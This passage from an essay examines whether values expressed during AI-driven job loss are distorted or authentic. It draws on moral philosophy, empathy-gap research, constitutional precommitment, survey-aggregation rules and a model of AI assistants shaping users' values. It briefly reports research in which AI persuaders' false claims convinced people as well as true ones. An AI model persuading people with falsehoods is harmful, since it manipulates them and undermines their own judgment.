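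A common objection to such standards is that ordinary people can't know how an all-knowing being would react. Kawall replies that they only need to predict the reaction reliably, just as people can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. They can use ordinary methods, such as gathering facts and talking to people who will notice biases they miss, and don't have to imagine being the all-knowing being.

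The reply works well for the false report, which anyone can check, but less well for a choice between security and freedom, on which well-informed people disagree. Kawall accepts that some cases are too complex for anyone to be certain.

### What she would stand by

Another approach looks at how the person's values fit together, without the all-knowing advisor. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act, so he acts against his own will when he gives in to it. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to follow it.

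By this standard, the claims worker's ranking is her own. She puts security first and, on reflection, wants to be someone who does. The ranking would not be her own if she hated how timid she had become and wished she could care about freedom as she used to.

Fear might have produced her endorsement too. If it did, we could ask whether she endorses that endorsement, and then ask the same question again at each further level. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire. But people can be very decisive when they are frightened, so decisiveness alone doesn't rule out the distorting influence of fear.

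In a 1991 paper, John Christman looked instead at how a desire came about. Roughly, he argued that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be able to reflect without self-deception, and nothing may block her reflection.

The claims worker probably wouldn't object to having learned how little her household had saved, but she probably would object to having changed because of a false report, so the 0.3 of the rise that came from the report isn't fully hers. Whether she meets Christman's conditions at all depends on whether a month of fear blocks reflection or just gives her something to reflect on, and the conditions don't specify how much fear is too much.

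### Sour grapes, false beliefs and manipulation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster described people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called the preferences that result adaptive preferences. They form without the person intending or noticing it, unlike preferences changed by a deliberate effort to want less. They also tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available again, whereas a preference learned by trying both options usually doesn't.

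An adaptive preference reflects a person's options more than what she cares about. If residents of an oppressive town report little interest in freedom, that may be because they are not free.

The claims worker's answers don't fit this pattern. She has lost security and values it more, which is the opposite of sour grapes. Her rating of freedom didn't fall either, though a researcher who saw only the centred scores might think it had and wrongly diagnose an adaptive preference.

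Suppose instead that no client would hire her as a freelancer and that she gradually lowered her rating of freedom to 4. Elster's worry would then apply. The designers could test it by checking whether her old rating returned once she could get freelance work again, but not if the transition had permanently removed such work.

A narrower standard would count a value as distorted only if it rested on false beliefs or manipulation. This handles the false report easily, but manipulation is harder to define. One possible test is whether the persuader could have convinced the person of anything, regardless of its merits. Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest manipulation by this test, since false claims by AI persuaders worked about as well as true ones.

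Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*, sees a problem with this test. People become attached to their home town and family, and would have become just as attached to different ones had they grown up elsewhere. Few would call this manipulation. Conversely, a message might work only because of its particular content and still seem more like brainwashing than persuasion.

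The table compares how the standards treat three possible causes of a change in the claims worker's answer. It leaves out Firth's standard because his observer judges the ranking itself rather than whether it is the worker's own.

| Standard | She saw how exposed she was | She believed a false report | She gave up on freedom because it was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Not distorted | Distorted | Perhaps not distorted, if freedom really is out of reach |
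| Endorsement on reflection | Not distorted | Not distorted while she endorses it | Not distorted while she endorses it |
| Acceptance of how the value arose | Not distorted | Distorted, if she would object to being misled | Distorted, if she would object once she noticed |
| No adaptation to what is out of reach | Not distorted | Not covered | Distorted |
| No false belief or manipulation | Not distorted | Distorted | Not distorted |

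Under all five standards, a change from the first cause isn't a distortion, at least if she can still reflect properly. So someone who calls the shift in values during an AI transition a distortion needs evidence that much of it comes from something other than people seeing their situation accurately. The surveys from past crises can't provide that evidence, because they recorded how far values moved but rarely why.

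The standards disagree most about the third cause. A fully informed advisor might think it kinder for her not to long for something she can never have, and so approve of the adjustment that troubled Elster. If AI permanently closed off some ways of living, this disagreement would apply to millions of people's answers.

### How calm and frightened people misjudge each other

Several of these standards depend on a person judging her own values under better conditions, most obviously when she is calm. But psychologists have found that calm people are bad at predicting what they would want when emotional, and vice versa.

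*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) calls these errors empathy gaps. In a cold-to-hot gap, a person in a neutral state underestimates how much fear, hunger or craving would change what she wants. People who have just eaten a large meal, for example, overestimate how well they will resist food later. In a hot-to-cold gap, a person in an emotional state overestimates how much of her desire will remain once the emotion has passed. Hungry people may expect to be tempted by chocolate cake even after a large meal.

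In one experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, people at a university gym read about three hikers lost without food or water. They were randomly assigned to read it either just before or just after at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise. Of those who read it before exercising, 57% thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% of those who read it afterwards. When asked about themselves in the hikers' place, 61% of the first group and 92% of the second chose thirst. The experiment showed that a passing state had changed the prediction, but not which group was right.

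A passing state can also affect choices about the future. Heroin addicts who had just received their maintenance medication put less value on getting an extra dose five days later than addicts who were about to receive theirs. Likewise, a resident who helps choose rules for the next twenty years may let today's fear influence her choice, even though she might not be afraid later.

Van Boven and colleagues attribute the gaps to how thoroughly emotion changes a person. Emotion directs attention, makes some events feel closer, affects how people interpret ambiguous things, and prompts particular actions. People have little insight into these effects as they happen. So the claims worker can't reliably say how much her fear has affected her answer, which weakens any standard that relies on her reflection.

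Still, the gaps don't favour the calm answer. In the quiet year she may have put freedom first partly because she couldn't imagine a month without wages. If fear is part of knowing vividly what insecurity is like, no one can fully have both the dispassion Firth wanted in a judge and the vivid knowledge Railton wanted.

The designers have the same problem. According to Van Boven and colleagues, people predict how others will react largely by imagining themselves in the others' place. Designers with secure jobs may therefore underestimate how much job insecurity affects the people they consult. They might dismiss the second answer as panic, even though they would give it themselves in her position.

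Most of this evidence comes from short-lived states such as thirst, craving and embarrassment. Researchers have also demonstrated hot-to-cold gaps less often than cold-to-hot ones, which Van Boven and colleagues suspect is because research on cold-to-hot gaps has more obvious uses, such as understanding addiction. The argument about distortion depends more on hot-to-cold gaps, since its premise is that frightened people mistake a temporary priority for a lasting one.

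### The trouble with an idealised self

Carlsmith raises a more basic objection to standards that appeal to an improved version of the person. The many ways of improving someone may lead to different values, and nothing outside the person determines which way is correct.

The standards look convincing in cases like Lonnie's, where the person has a settled aim and only misjudges the means. He wants to feel better, and milk won't help. Loeb (1995) observes that cases like this, in which a better-informed desire seems like progress, have been central to the appeal of full-information theories. But the claims worker's conflict is between two things she values, freedom and security, and she would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other even if she knew every fact about her prospects.

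The order in which she learned those facts might also matter. Suppose she spent a year meeting families ruined by unemployment and then a year meeting people who had lived under stifling governments. Meeting them in the reverse order might have left her with different values, even though she would have learned the same things. Railton suggested building up the fully informed self through a series of small changes in belief, but conceded that it was "a big 'if'" whether their order made no difference in the end.

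Carlsmith also asks how we would recognise a harmful change on the way to full information. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist might call the change brainwashing before she read the novel and insight afterwards. If her true values are whatever she would hold after learning everything, they may depend on whether that includes reading the novel, which the theory doesn't specify.

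Having full information might also require a mind so unlike hers that its wishes would mean nothing to her. Carlsmith imagines a galaxy-brained version of himself that wants to fill the world with patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to him. It isn't clear why he should defer to it.

One possible solution is to let people choose how to idealise themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI systems, does something similar by appealing in part to the kind of people we wish we were. But the claims worker may be as torn about what kind of person to become as she is about freedom and security. Her wishes about this could also be mistaken, and if they set the standard, nobody can use it to correct them. Using the wishes of her idealised self instead would be circular, because we would first have to know how to idealise her.

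Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related problem about what people want for its own sake. Zhuang argues that Railton's account either fails to explain why a person should care about what her fully informed self recommends or gives a circular explanation.

Defenders can reply that most reasonable procedures for idealising a person may produce roughly the same values, in which case it hardly matters which one the designers choose. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible and that some agreement is likely even if the results differ in detail. However, no one can run the procedures to check, and small differences between them would be most likely to change the result when two values are nearly tied.

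A more practical reply is to improve people's conditions in small steps, each of which they would approve of before the next one began. The designers could correct the false report, let the claims worker rest, wait until she had some income and then ask her again. By nearly every standard, her answer then would be better than the one she gave a month after her dismissal. These steps would remove the clearest errors without anyone having to define a perfect self.

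Small steps stop helping once the obvious problems are gone. Carlsmith asks why what a person values when calm should count for more than what she values when agitated, if there is no independent truth about what to value. Many people would still favor the calm values, but that is a value judgment that someone has to make. If the designers left it to the claims worker, she might tell them to follow her calmer self, or she might object that she had never had to worry about the rent when she was calmer.

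## The case that values expressed in a crisis are as authentic as any

The claims worker was calm in the quiet year because she had a wage, so her calm owed as much to her circumstances as her later fear did. This is one of several arguments that her second answer is as much her own as her first.

### Comfort is a circumstance too

A survey in a year without a crisis records what people care about while most of them have an income and company. Comfortable people can overlook a value they hold, because people seldom think about what they have never gone without. German students in lockdown rated freedom more highly than earlier students had, perhaps because the earlier students had no reason to notice how much it mattered to them.

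Calm questions may also be a poor way to elicit some values. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that the emotionally neutral questions of standard surveys are poorly suited to some of the ethical things people want to say about nature. A woman asked how much she would pay to save a forest may have no way to express what the forest means to her. A six-point scale may likewise fail to capture what work means to someone who has never come close to losing it.

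The best reply is that some circumstances are better than others for judging. People take a coat to the window to check its colour because they can tell more shades apart in daylight, even though daylight is only one kind of lighting. Fear narrows attention, so a frightened person may overlook some of what she cares about. Calm people therefore have an advantage in weighing one value against another, but the empathy gap suggests that being calm doesn't help them know what insecurity is like.

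### Fear as a way of noticing danger

Values would be poor guides if they never responded to events. Schwartz derives values from the requirements of survival, so we should expect people to care more about security when they are in danger.

Some philosophers support this argument by treating emotions as perceptions of value. Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), argues that fear represents a thing as fearsome much as sight represents it as round. Like sight, fear can be accurate or mistaken, and it can persist in someone who knows better. People who know that flying is safe often still fear it, just as the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we have measured them. If Tappolet is right, a person who feels no fear in a dangerous place fails to perceive that it is fearsome.

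In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish two ways an emotion can fail to fit its object. It can have the wrong shape, as when someone fears a harmless thing, or the wrong size, as when they are terrified of a small risk. The claims worker's fear has the right shape because her savings will last only three months. It is somewhat too large because she also believed the false report about unemployment benefit.

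In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady rejects the comparison between emotion and sight. Seeing a red car is normally reason enough to believe that the car is red, but someone who feels afraid needs a further reason to believe she is in danger, such as an unpaid bill or a growling dog, and that reason justifies her belief. Brady thinks that fear helps mainly by keeping a person's attention on a possible danger while she finds out whether it is real. By his account, the claims worker's fear is a good reason to go through her bank statements, but it isn't itself evidence about how much security matters.

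Even accurate fear may not justify a change in values. A driver who slows down on ice still wants to arrive safely and soon, but the ice has changed how to do that. The claims worker's second answer may reflect the same kind of adjustment. If the claims worker's values did change, and the danger made that change right, it may stop being right once the danger has passed.

### What upheavals have done to values

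A bolder argument is that upheaval can improve people's values, and the best examples come from the years after 1945. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. Its drafters wrote in the preamble that contempt for human rights had led to "barbarous acts", and they included a right to social security alongside freedom of opinion. In Britain, William Beveridge published his wartime plan for social insurance in 1942 and called for revolutions rather than patching. Labour won the 1945 election and launched the National Health Service three years later. Few people today would attribute these achievements to distorted values.

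It is less clear how much the Second World War shaped the welfare state and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Britain already had state pensions and a limited form of national insurance before 1914. New Zealand set up a broad social security system in 1938, and Sweden built one of the most generous welfare states without having fought. The Declaration's drafters began work in 1947, more than a year after the war ended, and took almost two years. They were reflecting on a catastrophe, whereas people surveyed during an AI transition would still be in the middle of one. Beveridge's plan is a better example of values expressed in a crisis because he wrote it during the war.

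Other crises led to persecution. In February 1349 the people of Strasbourg killed hundreds of Jews, whom they accused of spreading plague by poisoning wells, although the plague had not yet reached the city. In Germany the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, as unemployment soared. During the war that preceded the Declaration, the US army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from their homes and held them in camps, under an order President Roosevelt signed ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

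Crises therefore seem to make large changes in values easier without determining whether those changes are good. A list of famous cases can't show whether improvement is more common than persecution, because people choose the cases knowing how they turned out. They also judge the cases by present-day values, which the post-war settlement helped to form. Someone who grew up with the idea of human rights will tend to see the Declaration as a lesson learned and the camps as hysteria.

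### Where people find the true self

Psychologists have found a similar tendency in how people judge individuals. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments on the "true self", the part of a person that others see as who she really is. Lee and Feldman repeated two of those experiments with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025).

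In the first experiment, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. They then chose whether each change came from the person's true self, from a surface self made up of things learned from society, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. The tendency to attribute good changes to the true self more often than bad ones is far from universal. In a story about a boss, more participants attributed the change to the true self when the boss changed for the worse than when the boss changed for the better.

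The second experiment used changes on which liberals and conservatives disagree. In four stories a person moved towards conservative values, for example from atheism to religion, and in four others towards liberal values, for example from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling for the change.

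| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each side was more likely to attribute a change to a person's true self when it approved of the change. This difference was much larger than in the original study, which had only 201 participants.

*The True Self*, a review of this research by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, describes a related pattern in how people judge emotion. People blame someone less for a bad act if overwhelming emotion drove her to it, but they don't praise her less for a good act done in the same state. The review favours the explanation that people see the emotion as outside her true self in the first case and part of it in the second.

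Talk of distorted values could easily repeat this error. An observer who prizes freedom may think fear has hidden the claims worker's real values, while one who prizes order may think she is finally thinking clearly. People who worry about distortion tend to focus on the turn towards security and conformity. Americans scored higher on kindness after September 2001, also under the influence of a threat, but hardly anyone proposes to correct for that.

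Critics of crisis values can guard against the error by asking whether they would make the same charge if the change had gone the other way. Suppose a false report that jobs were plentiful had moved the claims worker towards freedom. Anyone who objects to the false report about benefits should object to this one too. Critics can partly separate the historical cases by the same method, because they can check the facts behind each case without first deciding which outcome they prefer. The wells in Strasbourg had not been poisoned, and a US federal commission later found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast. The atrocities that moved the Declaration's drafters had happened.

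The experiments are also limited as evidence against such critics, because they used short stories about strangers and show how people assign changes to a true self, not whether any particular assignment is wrong. Strohminger and her co-authors call the true self a fiction, since its contents depend on the observer's values and no evidence seems able to count against it. If they are right, nobody can defend either the claims worker's quiet-year answer or the later one by saying that it came from the worker's real self. "As authentic as any" would then mean only that no answer is more authentic than another. Accounts such as Frankfurt's and Christman's avoid this problem because they don't need a hidden self.

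### Whether there was an earlier value to distort

A survey can distort people's values only if they already had those values. Many psychologists doubt that people have a full set of preferences before anyone asks. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic borrows a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences best fits the third umpire.

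Much of that evidence comes from gambling. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. A typical pair of bets looked like this:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Players first chose which of two bets they would rather play, a safer one or a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

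A player who sticks to such answers can lose money without gambling. Suppose she prefers the safer bet but values it at 9 chips and the long shot at 15. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 15, let her exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 9. She then has no bet and 6 fewer chips, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

The main cause of the reversals seems to be the form of the question. People asked to name a price start from the amount they could win, since both are amounts of money, and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Neither the price nor the choice is clearly the player's real preference. The research collected in *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) found that decisions also depend on time pressure and wording,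 both of which could easily differ between a quiet year and a crisis.

AI developers may have the same problem in their data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the human ratings used to train chatbots often don't reflect genuine preferences. They distinguish four cases: a rater may have no view and answer only because the task requires it, form a view on the spot, make a mistake with the task, or express a preference she really holds.

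They looked for these in two datasets. In PRISM, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also used, some people had scored the same exchange more than once. One rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

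The evidence behind these striking examples is limited. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 repeated PRISM ratings, counting 25 as cases of having no view and 14 as views formed on the spot. They chose those 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The classification also depends partly on the topic. Inconsistent ratings of a greeting, for example, count as having no view because a greeting gives people little to have a view about. The PluriHarms analysis used only seven pairs of requests. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, which suggests that most people were responding to something fairly stable.

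Less consistent raters also judged the requests less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed these raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. That doesn't make the new verdicts more accurate, because removing any large group will reverse some close majorities, and people who rate nearly everything at 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that no one yet knows whether such filtering produces better models.

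If people form preferences while being asked about them, the claims worker may have had no settled ranking of freedom and security to distort. The most persuasive reply comes from Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, who helped develop this idea. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006), they hold that people construct particular preferences from more basic values. People can do this well or badly, depending partly on whether the cues they use are helpful or manipulative. A resident may have had no opinion about AI in public services before the survey but still have cared about her children and her independence. If a survey plays on her fears, she could form an opinion that serves neither.

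People can also learn to answer more consistently. Economists eventually eliminated the betting reversals in experimental markets, where players repeated the task, saw the results and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. Residents of a region that chooses its AI system only once don't get this practice.

The idea of constructed preferences doesn't particularly favour crisis answers. If no earlier ranking existed, the second answer neither distorted nor revealed one. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour and fits the person's related attitudes. A value that changed last month fails the first test even if the person had good reason to change it. It could still pass the others, for example if the claims worker gave the same answer to differently worded questions and turned down risky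 work she would once have taken.

### Who loses a voice

Discounting frightened people's answers is also politically harmful. Suppose 1,000 residents answer the region's survey, and 200 of them have lost their work to AI. Of those 200, 180 put security first, as do 340 of the other 800, so security has a 52% majority. If the designers exclude the displaced residents as too distressed to judge, its share falls to 42.5%. If they count each displaced resident as half a person, it falls to 47.8%. Either way, people who kept their jobs have decided how much protection everyone needs, and the designers can present the result as a technical correction.

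The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes the wrong done to a speaker when prejudice leads others to give her less credibility than she deserves. Displaced workers are at risk of this because their distress makes them easy to dismiss. But the experience that distresses them also teaches them how long a first benefit payment takes to arrive and what a month without wages does to a household.

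Whether the discount is unjust depends on the reason for it, however. Designers aren't prejudiced if they treat answers based on a report they know is false with caution, provided that they do the same for false reports that reassured people. Giving extra weight to fear could also let the answers of people who are only anxious outweigh those of displaced workers, because in 2026 many more people feared losing their jobs to AI than had lost them. Displaced workers don't speak for everyone a lasting decision would affect either, since many of those people are still children.

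This argument is therefore a stronger objection to excluding people than to questioning what their answers mean. The designers can believe the claims worker about what losing her job was like and still doubt her prediction of what she will want in ten years.

### The earlier self and the later one

If both answers are hers, the designers still have to decide which to follow. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about a related problem in personal decisions. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions of two kinds of transformation. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. It is personally transformative if it changes her point of view enough to revise her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example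 of both. Permanently losing an occupation might be another.

Paul's *The Transformative Experience* starts with a person who has to choose on behalf of her future self. If the experience will change what she values, she can't simply ask which option she would prefer, because her present and future selves may prefer different ones. Asking people who have already been through it doesn't settle the matter because, as the podcast Mindscape puts it in introducing an interview with Paul, their opinion doesn't establish whether the choice is good from the standpoint of those who haven't yet made it. A parent who is glad to have had children is judging with values that parenthood helped to form.

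The claims worker's later self has lived both with a wage and without one, while in the quiet year she knew only the first. One might give the later self authority for that reason, but coming later isn't enough. *At the Still Point of the Turning World* (Paul, 2022) describes Karl Marlantes, a US Marine in Vietnam who shot a frightened teenage boy at close range. At that moment he felt only the desire to kill, followed by intense pleasure. He felt unhappy about what he had done only much later. Marlantes had experienced more by then than when he enlisted, yet few people would take what he felt in combat to represent his whole life.

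The veteran seems a better judge because he has known peace, war and peace again. By that reasoning, the best judge of the claims worker's values is a future self who has lost her job and recovered from the loss. The designers can't consult her when they need an answer, and she may never exist if the transition never ends. Even if she does, she may have forgotten some of what she learned during the insecure months.

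Paul suggested in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person can choose such an experience to discover who she will become. That may help someone deciding whether to have a child, but not the claims worker, who never chose to lose her job. It also gives her no reason to let her earlier or later self make decisions that bind her neighbours.

### Authentic values and lasting decisions

The arguments above give a good deal of support to the claim that the values people express in a crisis are authentic, at least for people whose fear rests on facts. They give very little support to the separate but easily confused claim that those values should govern AI systems or institutions for the long term.

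Authentic values can be terrible. Some of the people who voted for persecution in the 1930s understood what they were voting for and endorsed it on reflection, so by Frankfurt's standard the hatred was their own. Authentic values can also suit only the conditions that produced them. If the disruption in the claims worker's region lasts three years and its AI system runs for twenty, then for its last seventeen years the system will follow values formed during a danger that has passed.

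Conversely, an answer can deserve a response without being authentic. A resident who puts security first only because she believed a false report needs accurate information, and perhaps some help in the meantime, whatever her true values are.

The values a person expressed in a quiet year were authentic too, but they also came from conditions that didn't last. Someone who opposes building crisis values into a long-lived system can argue that they fit circumstances that may soon change, without having to prove that they are distorted. If the disruption turned out to be permanent, that argument would count against the quiet-year values instead.

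## Correcting for the moment with earlier records, repeated surveys and deliberation

While the disruption is still going on, the designers could rely on what residents said before the layoffs, survey them repeatedly, or ask a different kind of question, so they don't have to permanently choose one of the claims worker's two answers.

### Ulysses and the quiet year

The simplest correction is for the designers to build the system on the quiet-year survey and disregard the later one. A well-known argument for this comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore him if he begs to be let go. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster used the story to explain precommitment, in which a person limits her own later choices because she expects to choose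 badly. Elster (2009), in *Ulysses Unbound*, notes that many writers see constitutions in the same way, as limits that a society places on itself because it knows it tends to make unwise decisions.

Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They have good grounds to trust the earlier one, because Circe had warned him about the Sirens, so he knew what he would want and gave orders for that case. The claims worker had no such warning in the quiet year and gave no orders. She only rated some portraits on a six-point scale, so if the designers let those ratings overrule her now, they are holding her to a commitment she never made.

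Some people with bipolar disorder instruct their doctors, while well, to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Those who have already had an episode know both states. Designers could similarly ask residents which answer to follow if they later lose their jobs and change their answers. But a resident who had never been out of work would have to guess what it would be like, and research on empathy gaps suggests that calm people guess badly.

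Constitution-makers often lack the calm assumed by writers who compare a constitution to chains that Peter puts on himself when sober to restrain himself when drunk. Elster points out that people usually write constitutions in a crisis, when Peter may not be sober. The French constitution of 1791, for example, had neither a second chamber nor judicial review to slow down an excited majority. Jackson, in *What's in a name?*, calls it a paradox that the crises that prompt people to write a constitution also prevent the deliberation a good one needs. She thinks people are unlikely to create a lasting constitution in one go after a conflict, and that they need a wider range of approaches.

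But a crisis doesn't always make the people writing a constitution selfish or rash. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement could have swept the first elections under majority voting, which Havel preferred. It chose proportional representation so that other parties, including the Communists, would win seats. Surveying people in a calm year doesn't correct every fault either, because a prejudice that a majority has held for generations will still appear.

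### What the quiet-year record lacks

The region's designers already have a survey from before the crisis, which most constitution-makers lack. But people who prepare for emergencies often prepare for the wrong ones. More than 90% of constitutions provide for emergencies, and fewer than one in ten of those mention an economic crisis. Similarly, if someone had asked the claims worker in the quiet year about AI in public services, she might have pictured a chatbot that explains tax forms, but probably not a system that decides how soon her unemployment benefit arrives.

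The designers also have to choose a baseline year. The choice may matter little among recent years, since Australians' values were stable from 2017 to 2019. It matters more over decades. Finns, for example, came to value power much less between 1991 and 2015. Someone who wanted the system to favour tradition could pick an early survey and call that year normal. Designers can guard against this by naming the baseline year before they look at the results, or by averaging several surveys from before the crisis.

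The claims worker's son was 17 in the quiet year, so a survey of adults would have left him out. If the region starts its system two years after that survey and runs it for twenty, nobody under 40 at the end will have been surveyed. Old constitutions raise the same problem. Holmes (1988) asks in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* why a framework that people ratified two centuries ago should have such power over lives today. Enslaved people and nearly all women had no vote on ratifying the US constitution.

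Ulysses's own plan was hardly democratic. *Constitutional political economy*, an article that compares him with the prophet Jonah, objects that a constitution modelled on Ulysses would benefit an autocratic ruler at other people's expense. People under such rulers have often suffered far more than Ulysses's crew, whose ears were plugged with wax.

Holmes defends constitutions on the grounds that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, so an earlier generation helps later ones by fixing a procedure. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that this isn't precommitment, because a community that settles on a procedure isn't trying to rule out particular decisions. His distinction suggests that residents could make better use of a quiet year by agreeing on when the designers must consult them and how to count the answers, while leaving the ranking of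 freedom and security open.

John P. Nelson's *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) gives a reason to worry less about the age of a baseline. Nelson relies on what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values, the goals that almost everyone in a society endorses even when they disagree about how to reach them. He argues that people's opinions of a new technology can change quickly as they learn about it, but the public values behind those opinions tend to change slowly because they come out of long political struggle and compromise. If he is right, a record of public values should remain usable for many years.

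Such a record wouldn't settle the claims worker's dilemma. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 Americans, over 90% supported physical liberty and over 90% supported physical safety and security. She would probably have supported both values before her dismissal and after it. Her two answers differ on which value should come first. Nelson accepts that people who share two values can still find that the two conflict.

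Going back to the baseline removes the crisis's fear from the answer, but it also removes whatever people have learned. In the earlier example, the claims worker's security rating rose by 0.7 points because she saw how little her household had saved and by 0.3 because she believed a false report. Using the baseline would remove the full 1.0-point rise, so the designers would correct an error of 0.3 but introduce one of 0.7.

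### Combining several surveys

A region that surveys its residents repeatedly can use what they learn without committing itself to what they say in one bad month. Suppose residents rate security at 4.0 on average before the layoffs, 4.6 during the worst of them and 4.2 after hiring has picked up. The system's designers need a rule for turning these ratings into a single target. They also need a target to use during the crisis, before the third survey.

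| Rule | Target after the second survey | Target after the third survey |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first result | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Follow the latest result | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Average all results equally | 4.30 | 4.27 |
| Average them, but count the crisis survey as half a survey | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Move a tenth of the way towards each new result | 4.06 | 4.07 |

By the third survey, the equally weighted average is higher than the latest rating. Averaging dilutes the effect of fear by an amount that depends on the survey schedule. If fear added 0.4 to the middle rating, a third of that, about 0.13, stays in the average. More of it stays if researchers survey more often in a crisis, as the Australian team did in 2020. With four crisis surveys at 4.6 instead of one, the average would be 4.43.

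Giving a crisis survey less weight avoids this, but someone has to decide which survey counts as one. The designers could settle that in advance, for instance by giving half weight to any survey taken while unemployment is above 8%. That would discount everyone's answers equally, which is less unfair than discounting only displaced workers' answers. But residents would still have less influence when the system's decisions mattered most to them.

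The best target depends on what the last rating reflects. If residents have permanently come to care more about security, 4.2 is right. If some fear remains and the rating will return to 4.0 in another year, the first result was right. Under the measurement model of standing values and passing states, researchers can distinguish these cases only through further surveys, and only if the fear ends.

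Averaging over people can also mislead. Suppose layoffs raise the importance of security by 0.8 points for 30% of residents and by 0.1 for the other 70%. The average rise is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, but nobody's rating has risen by that amount. If everyone started at 4.0, a target of 4.31 is 0.49 too low for the first group and 0.21 too high for the second. A target of 4.1 would match the larger group but be 0.7 too low for the smaller one.

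Designers can't avoid this choice for a shared budget, but they can for a service that can vary from person to person, for example by letting each resident decide how cautious the system should be with her own case. To see who belongs to which group, they have to survey the same people each time.

### A model of people and their AI assistants

The last rule in the table comes from a mathematical model by three researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant that estimates its user's values. They represented each person's values as 60 numbers and assumed that some set of values works best under current conditions. Those conditions drift slowly and sometimes jump. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate and the person's values change. Leaving out the influence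 of neighbours and small random changes, the equations are:

assistant's new estimate = old estimate + λ × (person's values − old estimate)

person's new values = old values + α × (assistant's estimate − old values) + w × (best values for current conditions − old values)

The learning rate λ sets how fast the assistant learns about the person, and w sets how fast the person adapts to new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate of her, which is always somewhat out of date. In their default settings, α and λ are 0.1 and w is 0.05.

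When conditions drift at a steady speed, a person's values trail behind by a fixed number of steps, equal to (α + λ) / (λ × w). She is 20 steps behind with no influence from the assistant, 40 at the default settings, and 120 if α rises to 0.5. Raising λ to 0.5 as well brings the lag back to 40. If the assistant learns ever more slowly, the lag grows without limit.

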